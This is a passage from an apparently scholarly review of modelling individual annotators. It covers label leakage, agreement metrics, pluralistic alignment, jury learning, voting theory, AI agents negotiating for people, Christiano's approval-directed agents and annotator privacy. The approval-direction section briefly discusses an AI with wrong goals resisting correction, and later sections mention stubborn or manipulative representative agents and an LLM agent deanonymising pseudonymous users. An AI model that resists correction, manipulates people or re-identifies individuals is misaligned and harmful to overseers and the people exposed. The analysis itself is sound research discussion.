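Opt-ICL and DeMeVa also used explanations, but Leonardelli and colleagues don't report whether these included explanations of test items. This matters because only explanations of items the person has already judged are legitimate evidence of how they think.

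The NLI error treats each of the three labels as a yes/no question, so one wrong label usually counts as two mistakes out of three. On that basis, Nguyen and Dang's system got roughly 81% of labels right, DeMeVa 66% and Opt-ICL 60%. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, which received no reasons for test items, got 64% right on a different split of the data. This suggests that DeMeVa and Opt-ICL perform about as well as one would expect without leaked reasons.

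Sarumi and colleagues report a more puzzling result for their two systems that produce explanations. Their earlier classifier had an F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missed labels, of 70.5. The post-hoc version scored 92.3 and the bridge version 93.9. They attribute the gain to modelling explanations.

As described, neither version had access to the annotator's real reason at test time. The post-hoc explainer saw real labels during training, but only the classifier's probabilities at test time. There is no obvious leak, which makes the gain harder to understand. Learning to write reasons can't have made the classifier's labels more accurate, because no training signal passes from either explainer back to the classifier.

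The baseline is probably part of the answer. The 70.5 comes from *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2025), which used a model built on fixed sentence embeddings, whereas the new classifier fine-tunes a stronger language model. The older model scored exactly 70.5 with four of five ways of representing annotators, and its competition entry had the same NLI error as always giving the most frequent label. The paper also lists those figures as error rates on the development data, where lower is better, so it isn't clear what 70.5 measures.

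The new scores are surprisingly high. The bridge version reproduced an annotator's exact set of labels 92.4% of the time, more often than Nguyen and Dang's system seems to have done when given the reasons. That is also above the ceiling of about 85% suggested by the NLI annotators who repeated their answers after two weeks, though those were different people labelling different items. Until someone explains the gain, it shouldn't count as evidence that written reasons help a model predict a person's labels. Training the same classifier with and without the reasons, and comparing the two versions on test items stripped of both labels and reasons, would test whether they do.

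A developer can also test any dataset for this kind of leak by training a model on the reasons without the items. If that model predicts the labels almost as well as the full system, the full system may be inferring the labels mostly from the reasons.

### Who agrees with whom

Accuracy for each person can also hide mistakes about how people relate to each other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Multi-Annotator Tendency Learning*, propose comparing the pattern of agreement among the predicted annotators with the pattern among the real ones. They calculate Cohen's kappa for every pair, once from the real labels (the grid M) and once from the predictions (M′). The difference of inter-annotator consistency, or DIC, is

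DIC = ‖M − M′‖ / ‖M‖

where ‖ ‖ means squaring every number in the grid, adding the squares and taking the square root. A perfect match gives 0.

Suppose annotators A and B have a kappa of 0.6 with each other, and each has a kappa of 0.2 with C. A model that gives all three the same predictions makes every kappa 1. Each pair appears twice in the grid, and each annotator agrees perfectly with themselves, so

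- top: √(2 × (0.4² + 0.8² + 0.8²)) = 1.70
- bottom: √(3 + 2 × (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²)) = 1.97

DIC is then 0.86, about as bad as the 0.86 to 0.93 that the paper reports for random predictions.

DIC and accuracy can rank models differently. On safety ratings of street photographs, MaDL was less accurate than PADL (46% against 52%) but preserved the pattern of agreement slightly better, with a DIC of 0.29 against 0.32 (lower is better). QuMAB did best on both measures.

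However, DIC doesn't check whether each prediction belongs to the right person. With only two annotators, a model could swap their answers and still score 0. The kappas among VariErr's four annotators all lie between 0.31 and 0.41, so a model that predicted everyone's answers perfectly but shuffled the names would have a DIC of at most about 0.15, better than any method in the paper's experiments. DIC is therefore useful only alongside a test of each person's own answers.

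### Language models as judges of personalisation

When there is no real answer to compare with, developers often ask a language model whether a response suits the person. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, found such judges too generous to personalised responses. People rated these responses no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while the model judges widely preferred them. The scores of reward models trained on the human ratings correlated only modestly with those ratings.

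The same study had three people and five language models judge which facts about a user should influence a reply. The models agreed strongly with each other but marked 20–40% more facts as relevant than people did. A developer who checks one model's judgments against another's could therefore find high agreement even when neither matches human judgment.

*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports a much better result. Nine graduate students in computer science saw a user's profile and chose the more personalised and useful of two responses, making 419 judgements in all. A model judge agreed with their majority choice in 90% of cases, with a kappa of 0.80. But the students judged what would suit someone else, and the majority vote removed the differences between them. The result shows that a model can predict what outsiders think fits a profile,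 but the user might disagree with both the model and the students.

The matching test that Chen and colleagues used avoids some of this difficulty because it has a correct answer, the annotator the model was imitating. But a low score could mean either that the model imitated the annotator poorly or that the judge failed to recognize a good imitation.

### Whether the reason explains the model's choice

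Sarumi and colleagues call one of their tests a test of faithfulness, but it measures how closely generated reasons match the annotator's in wording and meaning. This shows how well the model imitates the annotator's reasons, but even a reason that matches exactly may have played no part in the model's choice of label.

One of their examples shows the difference. The premise is that investment in information technology raised productivity growth, and the hypothesis is that investment in the financial sector did. The post-hoc explainer generated an explanation that the cause was information technology, "not the financial sector", and copied the classifier's probabilities (0.25, 0.22 and 0.55) into it. If these are in the order in which the paper lists the labels, the classifier gave neutral the highest probability, but the explanation reads like an argument for contradiction.

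Chen and colleagues' models write the label before the reason, so the reason can't have produced the label. If the models wrote the reason first, it could influence the label, though it might not. If an annotator's own reason was partly a rationalisation, a perfect imitation would reproduce that too.

To test whether a stated reason affects a model's label, a developer has to change the input and check whether the label changes. For images, researchers hide the regions that the model weighted most and check whether its accuracy falls more than when they hide random regions. For NLI, a developer can edit the detail that the reason mentions. Suppose a model of annotator 1 labels the newspaper item "neutral" and gives the reason that the premise sets no upper limit on the price. The developer could add to the premise that preprints never cost more than ten cents and run the model again. If the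 label is still "neutral", the missing limit probably didn't decide the original label.

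## Deciding whose judgements count and how to combine them

Suppose a developer has a model of each VariErr annotator that passes all of these checks. On the newspaper item, the four models still give three different answers, just as the annotators did. If the system can give only one answer, the developer has to choose among them, and more accurate models won't help because the annotators themselves disagree.

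### One user or many

How much this matters depends on whom the system affects. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it also takes account of everyone else it affects. In one example, a developer builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. It succeeds, but also makes users more politically polarised, and the developer keeps using it anyway. Modelling the developer's goals more accurately would not fix the polarisation.

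A model of one person may be enough for a system that drafts that person's emails. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue against building AI around preferences, but even they consider it "no great loss" if people who can't agree run separate systems, as long as those systems hardly affect anyone else. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, wants far more personalisation but makes a similar distinction. Tone, length and technical level can vary from person to person because they mainly affect the user, but factual accuracy and safety should be the same for everyone because they also affect others. Emails affect their recipients, so even a personal assistant needs some rules its user can't change.

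Serving one user also requires a model of that user, who is usually not one of the annotators. A faithful model of annotator 2 helps someone else only if they judge as annotator 2 does. Gârbacea expects personalisation to help people with minority preferences without harming anyone else, and cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text. But Eldagla and colleagues found almost no gain for real chatbot users, so personalisation may do little for the user even if it harms no one else.

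### What individual models can supply

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a system to serve people with different values. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In a hypothetical city, 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change.

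- A model with Overton pluralism presents every reasonable answer, in this case all three positions. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable.
- A model with steerable pluralism answers faithfully from a chosen perspective, such as that of someone who puts access for people with limited mobility first.
- A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, so about half of its responses favour a broad expansion.

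Annotator-specific models come closest to steerable pluralism, with the model steered to one person's perspective. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation to one user as a case of steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish the two, because predicting one user well doesn't show that a system represents the disagreements in a population. Their classification is safer for a shared system, since a developer could have an excellent model of one resident and know nothing about the rest of the city.

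To get Overton pluralism, a developer could run many individual models and summarise their answers. Modular Pluralism does this with models of communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a system in which a general model works with several community-specific models, and a separate model merges their outputs into one answer. With models of annotators, the summary could be limited to views that someone in the group holds, but it would also include their mistakes, such as annotator 4's claim that a piece of newspaper costs 5 dollars. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is some evidence for it or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Checking this requires further polling or expert judgement. Without that check, the system may present a fringe opinion as equal to a common one.

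To achieve distributional pluralism, a developer can count the individual models' answers, but the count describes the annotators, who may not represent the population. Suppose 80% of the annotators are under 40, and that 30% of the younger annotators and 60% of the older ones object to a remark. Then 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 36% of the annotators object. If the population is split evenly between the two age groups, a better estimate of the share of people who object is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 45%. This correction adjusts only for age, and it assumes that the few older annotators are typical of older people.

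A model can also match a population's overall answers while making large errors about the groups within it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A model that swaps these probabilities still correctly predicts 0.5 overall, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points. A developer with models of individual people can catch this error by checking the predictions for each person.

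Ordinary alignment training may reduce this kind of pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers with those of people in the United States, using a measure where 0 is a perfect match. The gap for Gemma 7B, a small Google model, rose from 0.36 to 0.52 after alignment training. Most of the other models they tested showed the same pattern, though all of these models are now old.

### Who the annotators are

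Few developers could claim that their annotators represent their users. OpenAI's 2022 paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* claimed only that its method aligned GPT-3 with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", a description that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues quote. This leaves open why everyone else should get a chatbot that follows that group's preferences.

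Fleisig and colleagues explain how groups of annotators become unrepresentative. American workers on Mechanical Turk, a popular site for hiring annotators, are whiter and younger than the US population. Projects often set no limit on how much one person can label, so a dataset may mostly reflect the views of its busiest annotators. And when only a few people see each item, there may be no one with the relevant background.

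Even in a representative group, annotators might not deserve equal votes, because some know more than others. A doctor trained to read a certain kind of scan should probably outweigh one who isn't, and a transgender reader may recognise an insult that other people miss. Fleisig and colleagues complain that projects readily recruit people for formal expertise but rarely for lived experience. If a developer gives someone more weight for their knowledge, the developer can partly test that knowledge by having the other annotators read the person's explanations, as in VariErr's second round, and checking whether they change their minds.

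Fairness is another reason to give some people's judgements more weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most would say yes, but the copyright holders would be harmed, so it might be right to give them a veto. For judgements of harm, the same paper suggests choosing annotators from the people most at risk, or even giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

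However, it isn't always obvious who is most affected. Removing an insulting comment protects its target but also silences the person who wrote it. Choosing people by demographic group also doesn't guarantee a particular point of view. Fleisig and colleagues cite work on hate speech in which race helped to predict annotators' answers but gender and education did not. Annotators' use of social media, and whether they thought toxic content was a problem, helped a great deal. Relying on the groups that hate speech targets also means asking them to read most of it, and they may get little in return.

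### Naming the jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) lets the developer choose openly whose judgements count. The system predicts how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment, then combines the predictions for a "jury" whose make-up the developer specifies, for instance six women and six men.

The model learned from 107,620 social media comments, which 17,280 people had rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Each comment had five ratings, so the average person gave about 31. To predict a person's rating, the model combines the text with what it has learned about that person and the groups they belong to, much as a film service predicts what a subscriber will like. To judge a comment, it draws 100 juries that fit the developer's specification, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median average. The comment counts as toxic if the result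 is 1 or more.

The verdict can depend on who is on the jury. Suppose the model predicts that every woman would rate a comment 1.6 and every man would rate it 0.6.

| Jury | Average rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 6 women, 6 men | (6 × 1.6 + 6 × 0.6) / 12 = 1.10 | toxic |
| 3 women, 9 men | (3 × 1.6 + 9 × 0.6) / 12 = 0.85 | not toxic |

The two juries reach opposite verdicts although the model predicts the same ratings for the same people, and this could happen even if every prediction were correct. Gordon and colleagues' system also searches for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. For the jury with three women, that change is replacing two men with women, since five women and seven men average 1.02. A moderator who learns that replacing two jurors would reverse the decision might want to review the comment personally.

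The result also depends on how the ratings are combined. If four of twelve jurors give a comment 4 and the other eight give it 0, the average is 1.33 and the comment counts as toxic, but a majority vote would keep it because two thirds of the jury saw nothing wrong with it.

On comments not used in training, the system's predictions of an individual's rating were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone. A version given people's groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals. Much of the gain may come from knowing how strict each person is. Gordon and colleagues mention earlier work on the same data in which just shifting the standard prediction up or down for each person made it far more accurate.

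The standard model was also less accurate for some groups of annotators than for others. Its average error was 0.83 for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators, compared with 0.62 and 0.65 for jury learning.

Jury Learning asked moderators of online communities, mainly on Discord and Reddit, to fill twelve jury seats. The share of non-White jurors in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, where 74% of annotators were White. Using these juries in place of the standard model changed about 14% of decisions, mostly on comments that divided annotators more than usual. Some of those decisions probably changed because the jury model made better predictions, since it also predicted the average rating of the dataset's own annotators more accurately than the standard model did, with an error of 0.27 against 0.41. Comparing the moderators' juries with one that mirrors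 the dataset, using the jury model for both, would show how many decisions changed because of the jurors.

A developer can choose a jury badly. Gordon and colleagues warn that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier, and that a company might blame the jury for decisions that are the company's own responsibility. They want companies to publish their juries and let outsiders try different ones. Critics could then at least object to the makeup of a particular jury, which they can't do when labels come from a majority vote among unknown annotators.

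### Voting rules and Arrow's theorem

Once the jurors are chosen, someone has to choose a rule for combining their answers. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules that differ in how much inequality they accept, and the scores alone can't determine which rule is right. Suppose three people score response A at 9, 9 and 1, and response B at 5, 5 and 5. A wins on the average, by 6.3 to 5. B wins by 5 to 4.3 if the developer multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, which penalises very low scores. B also wins, by 5 to 1, if only the lowest score counts.

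It would be convenient if one rule were simply the best. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, in one important sense, there isn't one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* gives his conditions for turning individual rankings into a group ranking:

- The rule works for any coherent set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
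- No single person's preferences always decide the result.
- The group's choice between two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With three or more options, no rule meets all four conditions. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies this result to chatbots trained on human feedback and concludes that any rule meeting the other three must let one person make every decision.

Ordinary chatbot training breaks the last condition, because reward models trained on anonymous comparisons rank responses by Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues showed. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people prefer red to green and green to blue, and three prefer blue to red and red to green. Red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two, so red comes first. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two, so including green changes the winner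 even though nobody ranks it first. In the same way, how a reward model ranks two responses can depend on which other responses were in the training data.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, though, when there are only two options, such as keeping or removing a comment. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority vote is then the only rule that treats all voters equally, treats both options equally, never turns the result against an option that gains support, and lets one changed vote break a tie. May's result doesn't determine who should vote.

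The theorem also loses its force if some rankings never occur. Suppose three people rank a lenient, a moderate and a strict moderation policy:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lenient | moderate | strict |
| 2 | moderate | strict | lenient |
| 3 | strict | lenient | moderate |

Two of the three prefer lenient to moderate, two prefer moderate to strict, and two prefer strict to lenient, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The cycle arises because person 3 prefers both extremes to the middle. If everyone had a favourite point on the scale and liked policies less the further they were from it, there would be no cycle. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, applies this result of Duncan Black's to a cycle of this kind. A developer with individual models could check how many annotators have rankings like person 3's.

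Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to use more than rankings. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) points out that the result applies to rules that use only the order in which people rank the options. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) notes that the theorem's constraints may not apply to AI systems, and Gârbacea concedes that they don't carry over directly to reward models. If a rule can also use how strongly people feel, fair rules exist, including averaging. But using them requires assuming that one person's 4 means the same as another's. The Par annotators used their scale so differently that this assumption can fail badly even on a question as mundane as whether two sentences are paraphrases.

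Individual models make it easy to try out different rules, because a developer can use each model to rank or score as many responses as necessary. But annotators who know that a model will vote on their behalf have a reason to exaggerate. With three or more possible outcomes, every non-random voting rule based on rankings, except a dictatorship, sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences, and a model trained on exaggerated answers will reproduce the exaggeration.

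### From a sample to a population

Most people whom a chatbot affects will never label anything. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, asks when a sample of answers can stand for all of them. Each data point in this framework is one person's preference on one issue, drawn at random from the population and from the issues that matter. The chatbot's training then picks one policy from those the model can learn. When every issue has two possible outcomes, a policy's share of agreement in the sample will be within ε of its share in the population, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of answers is at least

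(c / ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

Here c is a constant and V measures how flexible the set of possible policies is. Halving the permitted error takes slightly more than four times as many answers. A more flexible set also requires more answers, because its policies can fit quirks of the sample that the population doesn't share. Given enough answers, the policy that agrees with the most answers in the sample comes close to the best possible result for the population.

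The guarantee depends on drawing people at random. All of VariErr's answers come from four people, and another thousand answers from the same four would provide no more information about anyone else. Models of individual people could help by predicting how each person would answer questions they were never asked. However, the models' errors then add to the sampling error, and errors that many models share don't average out.

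Qiu proves impossibility results much like Arrow's for issues with three or more outcomes, so any method of combining judgements must give up one of the desirable properties. Collecting more answers makes the sample more accurate, but it doesn't change this.

### Agents that argue for people

All these methods count fixed opinions, whereas people in a discussion can persuade each other or find a compromise. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether AI agents can do this on people's behalf. An agent interviews a person about a policy question and then argues for that person in a written discussion with other people's agents. After each round, another AI system revises a draft of the policy.

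The first tests used simulated people. In 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, the simulated people agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible point. The researchers therefore switched to a task with more conflict, dividing a budget between four priorities. They measured a person's influence by how close the final budget came to the one that person wanted. If someone wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 25 each, the differences add up to 40 points. The similarity score is 100 minus half of that total, or 80.

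In 5,947 such discussions, several factors unrelated to whose view was better or more common affected how much influence people had. People had more influence if they told their agent to write longer messages, be less cooperative or ask for specific amounts. Exaggerating the amounts also helped, but less than stating them plainly. Agents had more influence if they spoke later or were based on Claude Opus 5, and less if they were based on Mistral Large.

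This could be a problem especially for annotator-specific models. A model that accurately imitates VariErr's wordiest annotator would presumably write long messages too, and might win more arguments simply because of their length.

In the main experiment, 746 people from the United States tried three ways of setting a budget. They joined a discussion with four AI agents, sent an agent to take their place in it, or were interviewed by a single AI system that then wrote the budget alone. On average, they liked taking part most, sending an agent second, and relying on the single system least. The table shows how much each of the first two methods improved on the single system, in standard deviations.

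| Measure | Sending an agent | Taking part | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction, comparing all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

Anthis and colleagues report the 68% and the 82%, and the other two shares can be calculated from their rounded results. The 68% is the most favourable of three possible figures for satisfaction. The result for fairness is stronger, because the remaining difference between sending an agent and taking part was not statistically significant.

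The "direct" discussion was also strange because it put one person among four machines, and some participants struggled to keep up. People were evenly split between sending an agent and joining a discussion among humans, but nobody in the study had experienced such a discussion. The figures measure how people felt about the procedure, not whether the agents argued as those people would have, although participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately.

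Participants also changed their minds a little more when they took part themselves, moving 15.4% of their own budget on average, compared with 13.9% when they sent an agent. The loss may be small in one budget exercise, but it could be larger if people routinely stayed away from discussions that might have persuaded them.

People whose agents were less cooperative liked being represented more, compared with taking part themselves. One participant felt that their agent "was steamrolled". If stubborn agents are both more popular and more influential, everyone has a reason to want one. Four in five participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how many turns each agent gets, but they haven't tested this.

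### Agreed standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that following preferences, whether one person's or everyone's, is the wrong goal for alignment. When annotators compare two responses, they are usually judging which is more helpful, truthful or harmless by a standard that someone else has set, rather than reporting what they want for themselves. Their answers are therefore evidence about that standard, and on this view it is a mistake to train a model to reproduce one annotator's departures from it.

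Preferences are also a poor target for a system that someone uses for years. They change as people learn, and people adapt them to bad circumstances, so someone with few options may stop wanting more. A system that aims to satisfy preferences could even succeed by changing them. Adding up everyone's preferences requires comparing one person's gains with another's losses, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say nobody can do without further moral argument. They would instead have the people affected negotiate standards for each role that AI plays, as societies already do for doctors or drivers. An assistant, for example, should respect its user's values, admit when it doesn't know what the user wants and refuse to harm others. *Positive Alignment* (2026) takes up the same idea and calls for fair public deliberation to justify the standards.

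This is a serious objection to treating any annotator's answers as the final goal, but a weaker one to modelling individuals, because people who accept the same standard still apply it differently. Chew and colleagues' imaginary annotators did so with the sarcastic comment "Whatever you say, boss." A moderator could not have decided what to do with that comment from a rule against offensive remarks alone. Individual models can show where a rule leaves room for disagreement and so needs more negotiation.

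The people affected may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on a few principles is easier than agreeing on how to rank every outcome, and that a system could follow the rules that people *would* accept if they bargained. But someone then has to predict what people would accept, which again requires models of individuals and a decision about whose to include.

### Views a system should not serve

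Some judgements arguably shouldn't count. If an annotator consistently rates racist abuse as harmless, a model that imitates them accurately will do the same, and the annotator's consistency and the model's accuracy don't justify using it. Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers may rule out some perspectives, and *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) proposes excluding extremist or particularly harmful views from personalisation.

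Someone still has to decide which opinions count as reasonable, and whoever does can abuse that power. If an opinion needs significant public support to qualify, a small minority with a good argument but little evidence yet could be excluded. Gârbacea wants people to deliberate openly about the limits and be able to contest them, so even the most personal system depends on a collective decision.

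Personal models that stay within such limits might still divide the public. Social media feeds have already shown people less of what the other side thinks. A chatbot could go further, because it also explains and summarises the news. If everyone's chatbot reasons like its user, people may lose the shared facts they need to argue productively. *Personalisation within bounds* raised this concern early in 2023, and Gârbacea, who favours personal models, shares it. Both argue largely by analogy with feeds and search engines, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

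A single chatbot for everyone has the opposite problem. Gârbacea cites an experiment in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. The proposed compromise is to personalise both emphasis and style while exposing users to other views. Emphasis is difficult to personalise because two equally accurate summaries of the same report can leave readers with different beliefs, depending on which facts come first.

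## Choosing which of a person's judgements to copy, and protecting that person

People revise their answers, so a developer who has decided whose judgements count also has to decide which version of them to copy. On the newspaper item, annotator 2 first chose contradiction, but later rejected their own reason for it and accepted both reasons for neutral.

| Version of the judgement | Annotator 2's answer | How a developer can get it |
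|---|---|---|
| First answer | contradiction | ask once |
| After reading the others' reasons | presumably neutral | ask for a review |
| After long reflection | unknown | only by predicting it |

Weber-Genzel and colleagues count the first answer as an error because the only annotator who gave it withdrew it. But annotators 3 and 4 accepted the reason for it, so a rule based on the other annotators' judgements would keep the answer.

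Whether to copy an annotator's first or revised answer depends on what the model is for. A shop that wants to know how customers will misread a price notice needs first answers, because customers won't see anyone else's reasons. If a model checks contracts on annotator 2's behalf, annotator 2 would surely prefer the revised answer.

The other annotators may have influenced the revised answer, though. A developer could check by having the person review items in three steps, seeing first the item alone, then their own earlier reason, and finally everyone's reasons. If annotator 2 switched to neutral at the first step, the original answer was probably a slip. A switch at the second step would suggest that they had noticed a flaw in their own reasoning, and a switch at the third would suggest that the others had persuaded them.

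Annotators are sometimes unsure when they review their own reasons. In another VariErr item, the hypothesis is that the Jesuits' presence in Asia helped to convert local people and so to expand territory. Annotator 2 chose contradiction and wrote, "They did not try to expand their territory." When the annotators later reviewed this reason, the other three accepted it, but annotator 2 answered "I don't know". Nobody rejected the reason, but a developer who trains only on reasons that their own writers endorse would drop it.

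### Copied mistakes and prejudice

An exact imitation copies a person's mistakes and prejudices along with everything else, and the consistent ones are the easiest to learn.

Chew and colleagues class ideological bias, like lack of expertise, as a stable tendency that makes someone's answers less accurate. But if an annotator always rates insults against one group as harmless, this could be a bias that distorts their judgement or what they sincerely believe. The labels would be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the data whether to correct the labels.

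If the developer deletes every answer that other annotators reject, they bring back the group standard that an annotator-specific model was meant to avoid. If they use their own judgement to choose which answers to delete, the model imitates the annotator as edited by the developer. And if deletion removes all of the person's judgements about one group of people, the model will fall back on what it learned from other people's text.

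This is a good argument against hidden editing, but it doesn't show that unedited imitation is better. Ordinary training on many people's answers doesn't avoid the problem either, because developers were already fitting models to a few people's judgements without presenting the models that way. *Personalisation within bounds* reports that five contractors supplied half the data for one OpenAI system, and that about 20 workers supplied 80% of an Anthropic dataset.

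Misreadings are easier to deal with than prejudices, because annotators can check them against the text and will usually want to correct them. For contested views, a developer could leave the answers in the data and restrict what the system does with them. A researcher studying moderators may need an accurate prediction that one of them would tolerate racist abuse, but a website doesn't have to act on that prediction. The outside standard is then an explicit rule that people can dispute.

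### Christiano's single overseer

Some early proposals in AI alignment went much further and defined good behaviour by what one particular person would say after long reflection. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to specify a goal of this kind for a very powerful AI. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for describing how to find out what is good instead of listing it. In Christiano's version, a simulated human thinks in a hypothetical environment with enormous resources, and the AI adopts whatever values that person eventually settles on. Christiano did not consider this an adequate way to control AI, but he thought it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences.

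He later proposed a design that chooses one action at a time. *Abstract approval-direction* describes an agent that picks the action a with the highest value of

V(a) = how good the operator would judge a to be after reflecting on it

Making this exact requires defining who the operator is and what counts as reflection. The main advantage of approval-direction is that mistakes should be easier to correct. An AI with the wrong goal has a reason to resist being changed, whereas an approval-directed agent should accept a correction if the operator would approve of it. The drawback is that the agent will pass over a brilliant action if the operator wouldn't recognise it as good.

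Such an agent depends on a model of one person's judgements, so it matters how that person rates actions. Suppose the agent estimates a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and assumes the operator knows whether it will. If the operator rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the operator rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent takes the detour. Annotators who choose a single best label give the first kind of rating. A model trained on those labels can learn which answer they would probably choose, but not how bad they would consider each mistake.

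The proposals also assume a lot about the operator:

- **Reflection improves their judgement.** Christiano worried that very long reflection might make someone care less about the real world, or convince them that they live in a simulation. He thought that a few hours at a desk would be safer and easier to predict.
- **Their judgements fit together.** Otherwise, a series of steps they approve of could lead to a result they would reject.
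- **They are hard to fool.** An agent that searches through enough plans may find one whose description wins approval for bad reasons. Rating single actions makes this less likely, as does an operator who is more capable than whatever proposes the actions.

One objection is that a person may not have a single reflective view. If people's moral opinions depend heavily on their surroundings, the view they reach will depend on what they read and whom they talk to while reflecting. Another objection, from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a model of a human could learn the wrong general rule, for instance that the human approves of whatever maximises some quantity. The model might then take disastrous actions in situations unlike those in its training data. A third objection is that relying on a single operator, however wise, leaves out everyone else the system affects.

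Nobody can check a prediction of what an annotator would conclude after reflection if that reflection never took place. In VariErr's second round, each annotator spent about 15 hours on 500 items, or less than two minutes per item. A developer can test a model against judgements like these, but has no grounds for presenting the model's output as the annotator's considered view.

### Annotators who can be recognised

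The habits that let a model imitate an annotator can also reveal who that annotator is. Fifty explanations were nearly always enough to tell which of VariErr's four annotators had written them. Identifying someone by name is usually much harder than choosing among four people, but an attacker may be able to start from a short list, such as the one VariErr's published description of its annotators provides. Anyone with other writing by those candidates could try to match it to the numbered explanations.

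Attackers may not need a short list either. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent internet access and pseudonymous profiles or conversations. The agent re-identified users of the discussion site Hacker News and participants in Anthropic's interviews, with few false matches. The team's method for matching people across two databases extracts identifying details, uses embeddings to find similar profiles, and then has a language model compare the best candidates. It works on ordinary text, whereas a well-known earlier attack on Netflix users needed structured data. In one test, the researchers split each Reddit user's history in two by date and tried to match the halves. An attacker trying to link one annotator's work on two projects would face a similar task.

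Annotators rarely mention a job or home town when they explain NLI labels, so the method would probably work less well on VariErr than on conversations. Explanations of why a remark is hurtful are riskier, because annotators may draw on their own lives. Developers who recruit annotators for their lived experience are therefore asking for the kind of detail that makes those annotators easiest to identify.

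Releasing a model instead of the data doesn't solve this. An annotator's adapter can generate as many explanations in that person's style as an attacker wants, so a developer should protect it as carefully as the original answers. Giving annotators a new code every ten items would make their work harder to link, but it would also prevent a model from learning their habits. Restricting access protects annotators better than replacing their names with codes.

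### Consent and withdrawal

Chen and colleagues say that developers should keep annotators anonymous and use models of them only with appropriate consent and data governance. A person who agrees to label 500 sentences has not thereby agreed to let a model label more sentences as they would, perhaps in place of paid work. The developer should explain this possible use before the person starts.

People can easily withdraw their data before a model is trained on it. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 American students and let them delete any exchange. Six students removed 14 queries in total. Withdrawal is much harder after training, and *Personalisation within bounds* says it is unclear how anyone could enforce a right to be forgotten against a large language model.

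If annotator 2 withdrew, a developer could delete that person's adapter without touching the others. With CAPO, however, the other adapters have also learned from annotator 2's answers, as examples to reject. The developer would have to go back to the other three annotators' fine-tuned adapters, each trained only on that annotator's own data, and repeat CAPO without annotator 2's answers. The classifier that chose which version of each model to keep would also need retraining. Each CAPO run takes less than an hour of computing, so this is feasible, but only if the developer has kept the earlier adapters and a record of which answers each model used. Nobody can recall copies that other people have downloaded.

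Withholding some answers may protect people less than they expect. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) compared 15 algorithms on 46 datasets. The algorithms tended to be more accurate for people who agreed with other annotators, but accuracy had no statistically significant relationship with how much training data a person had contributed. This comparison was between different people, so it doesn't show what happens when one person removes half their answers. Still, someone with common opinions may be predictable from other people's data even if they contribute very little.

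### Impersonation and private traits

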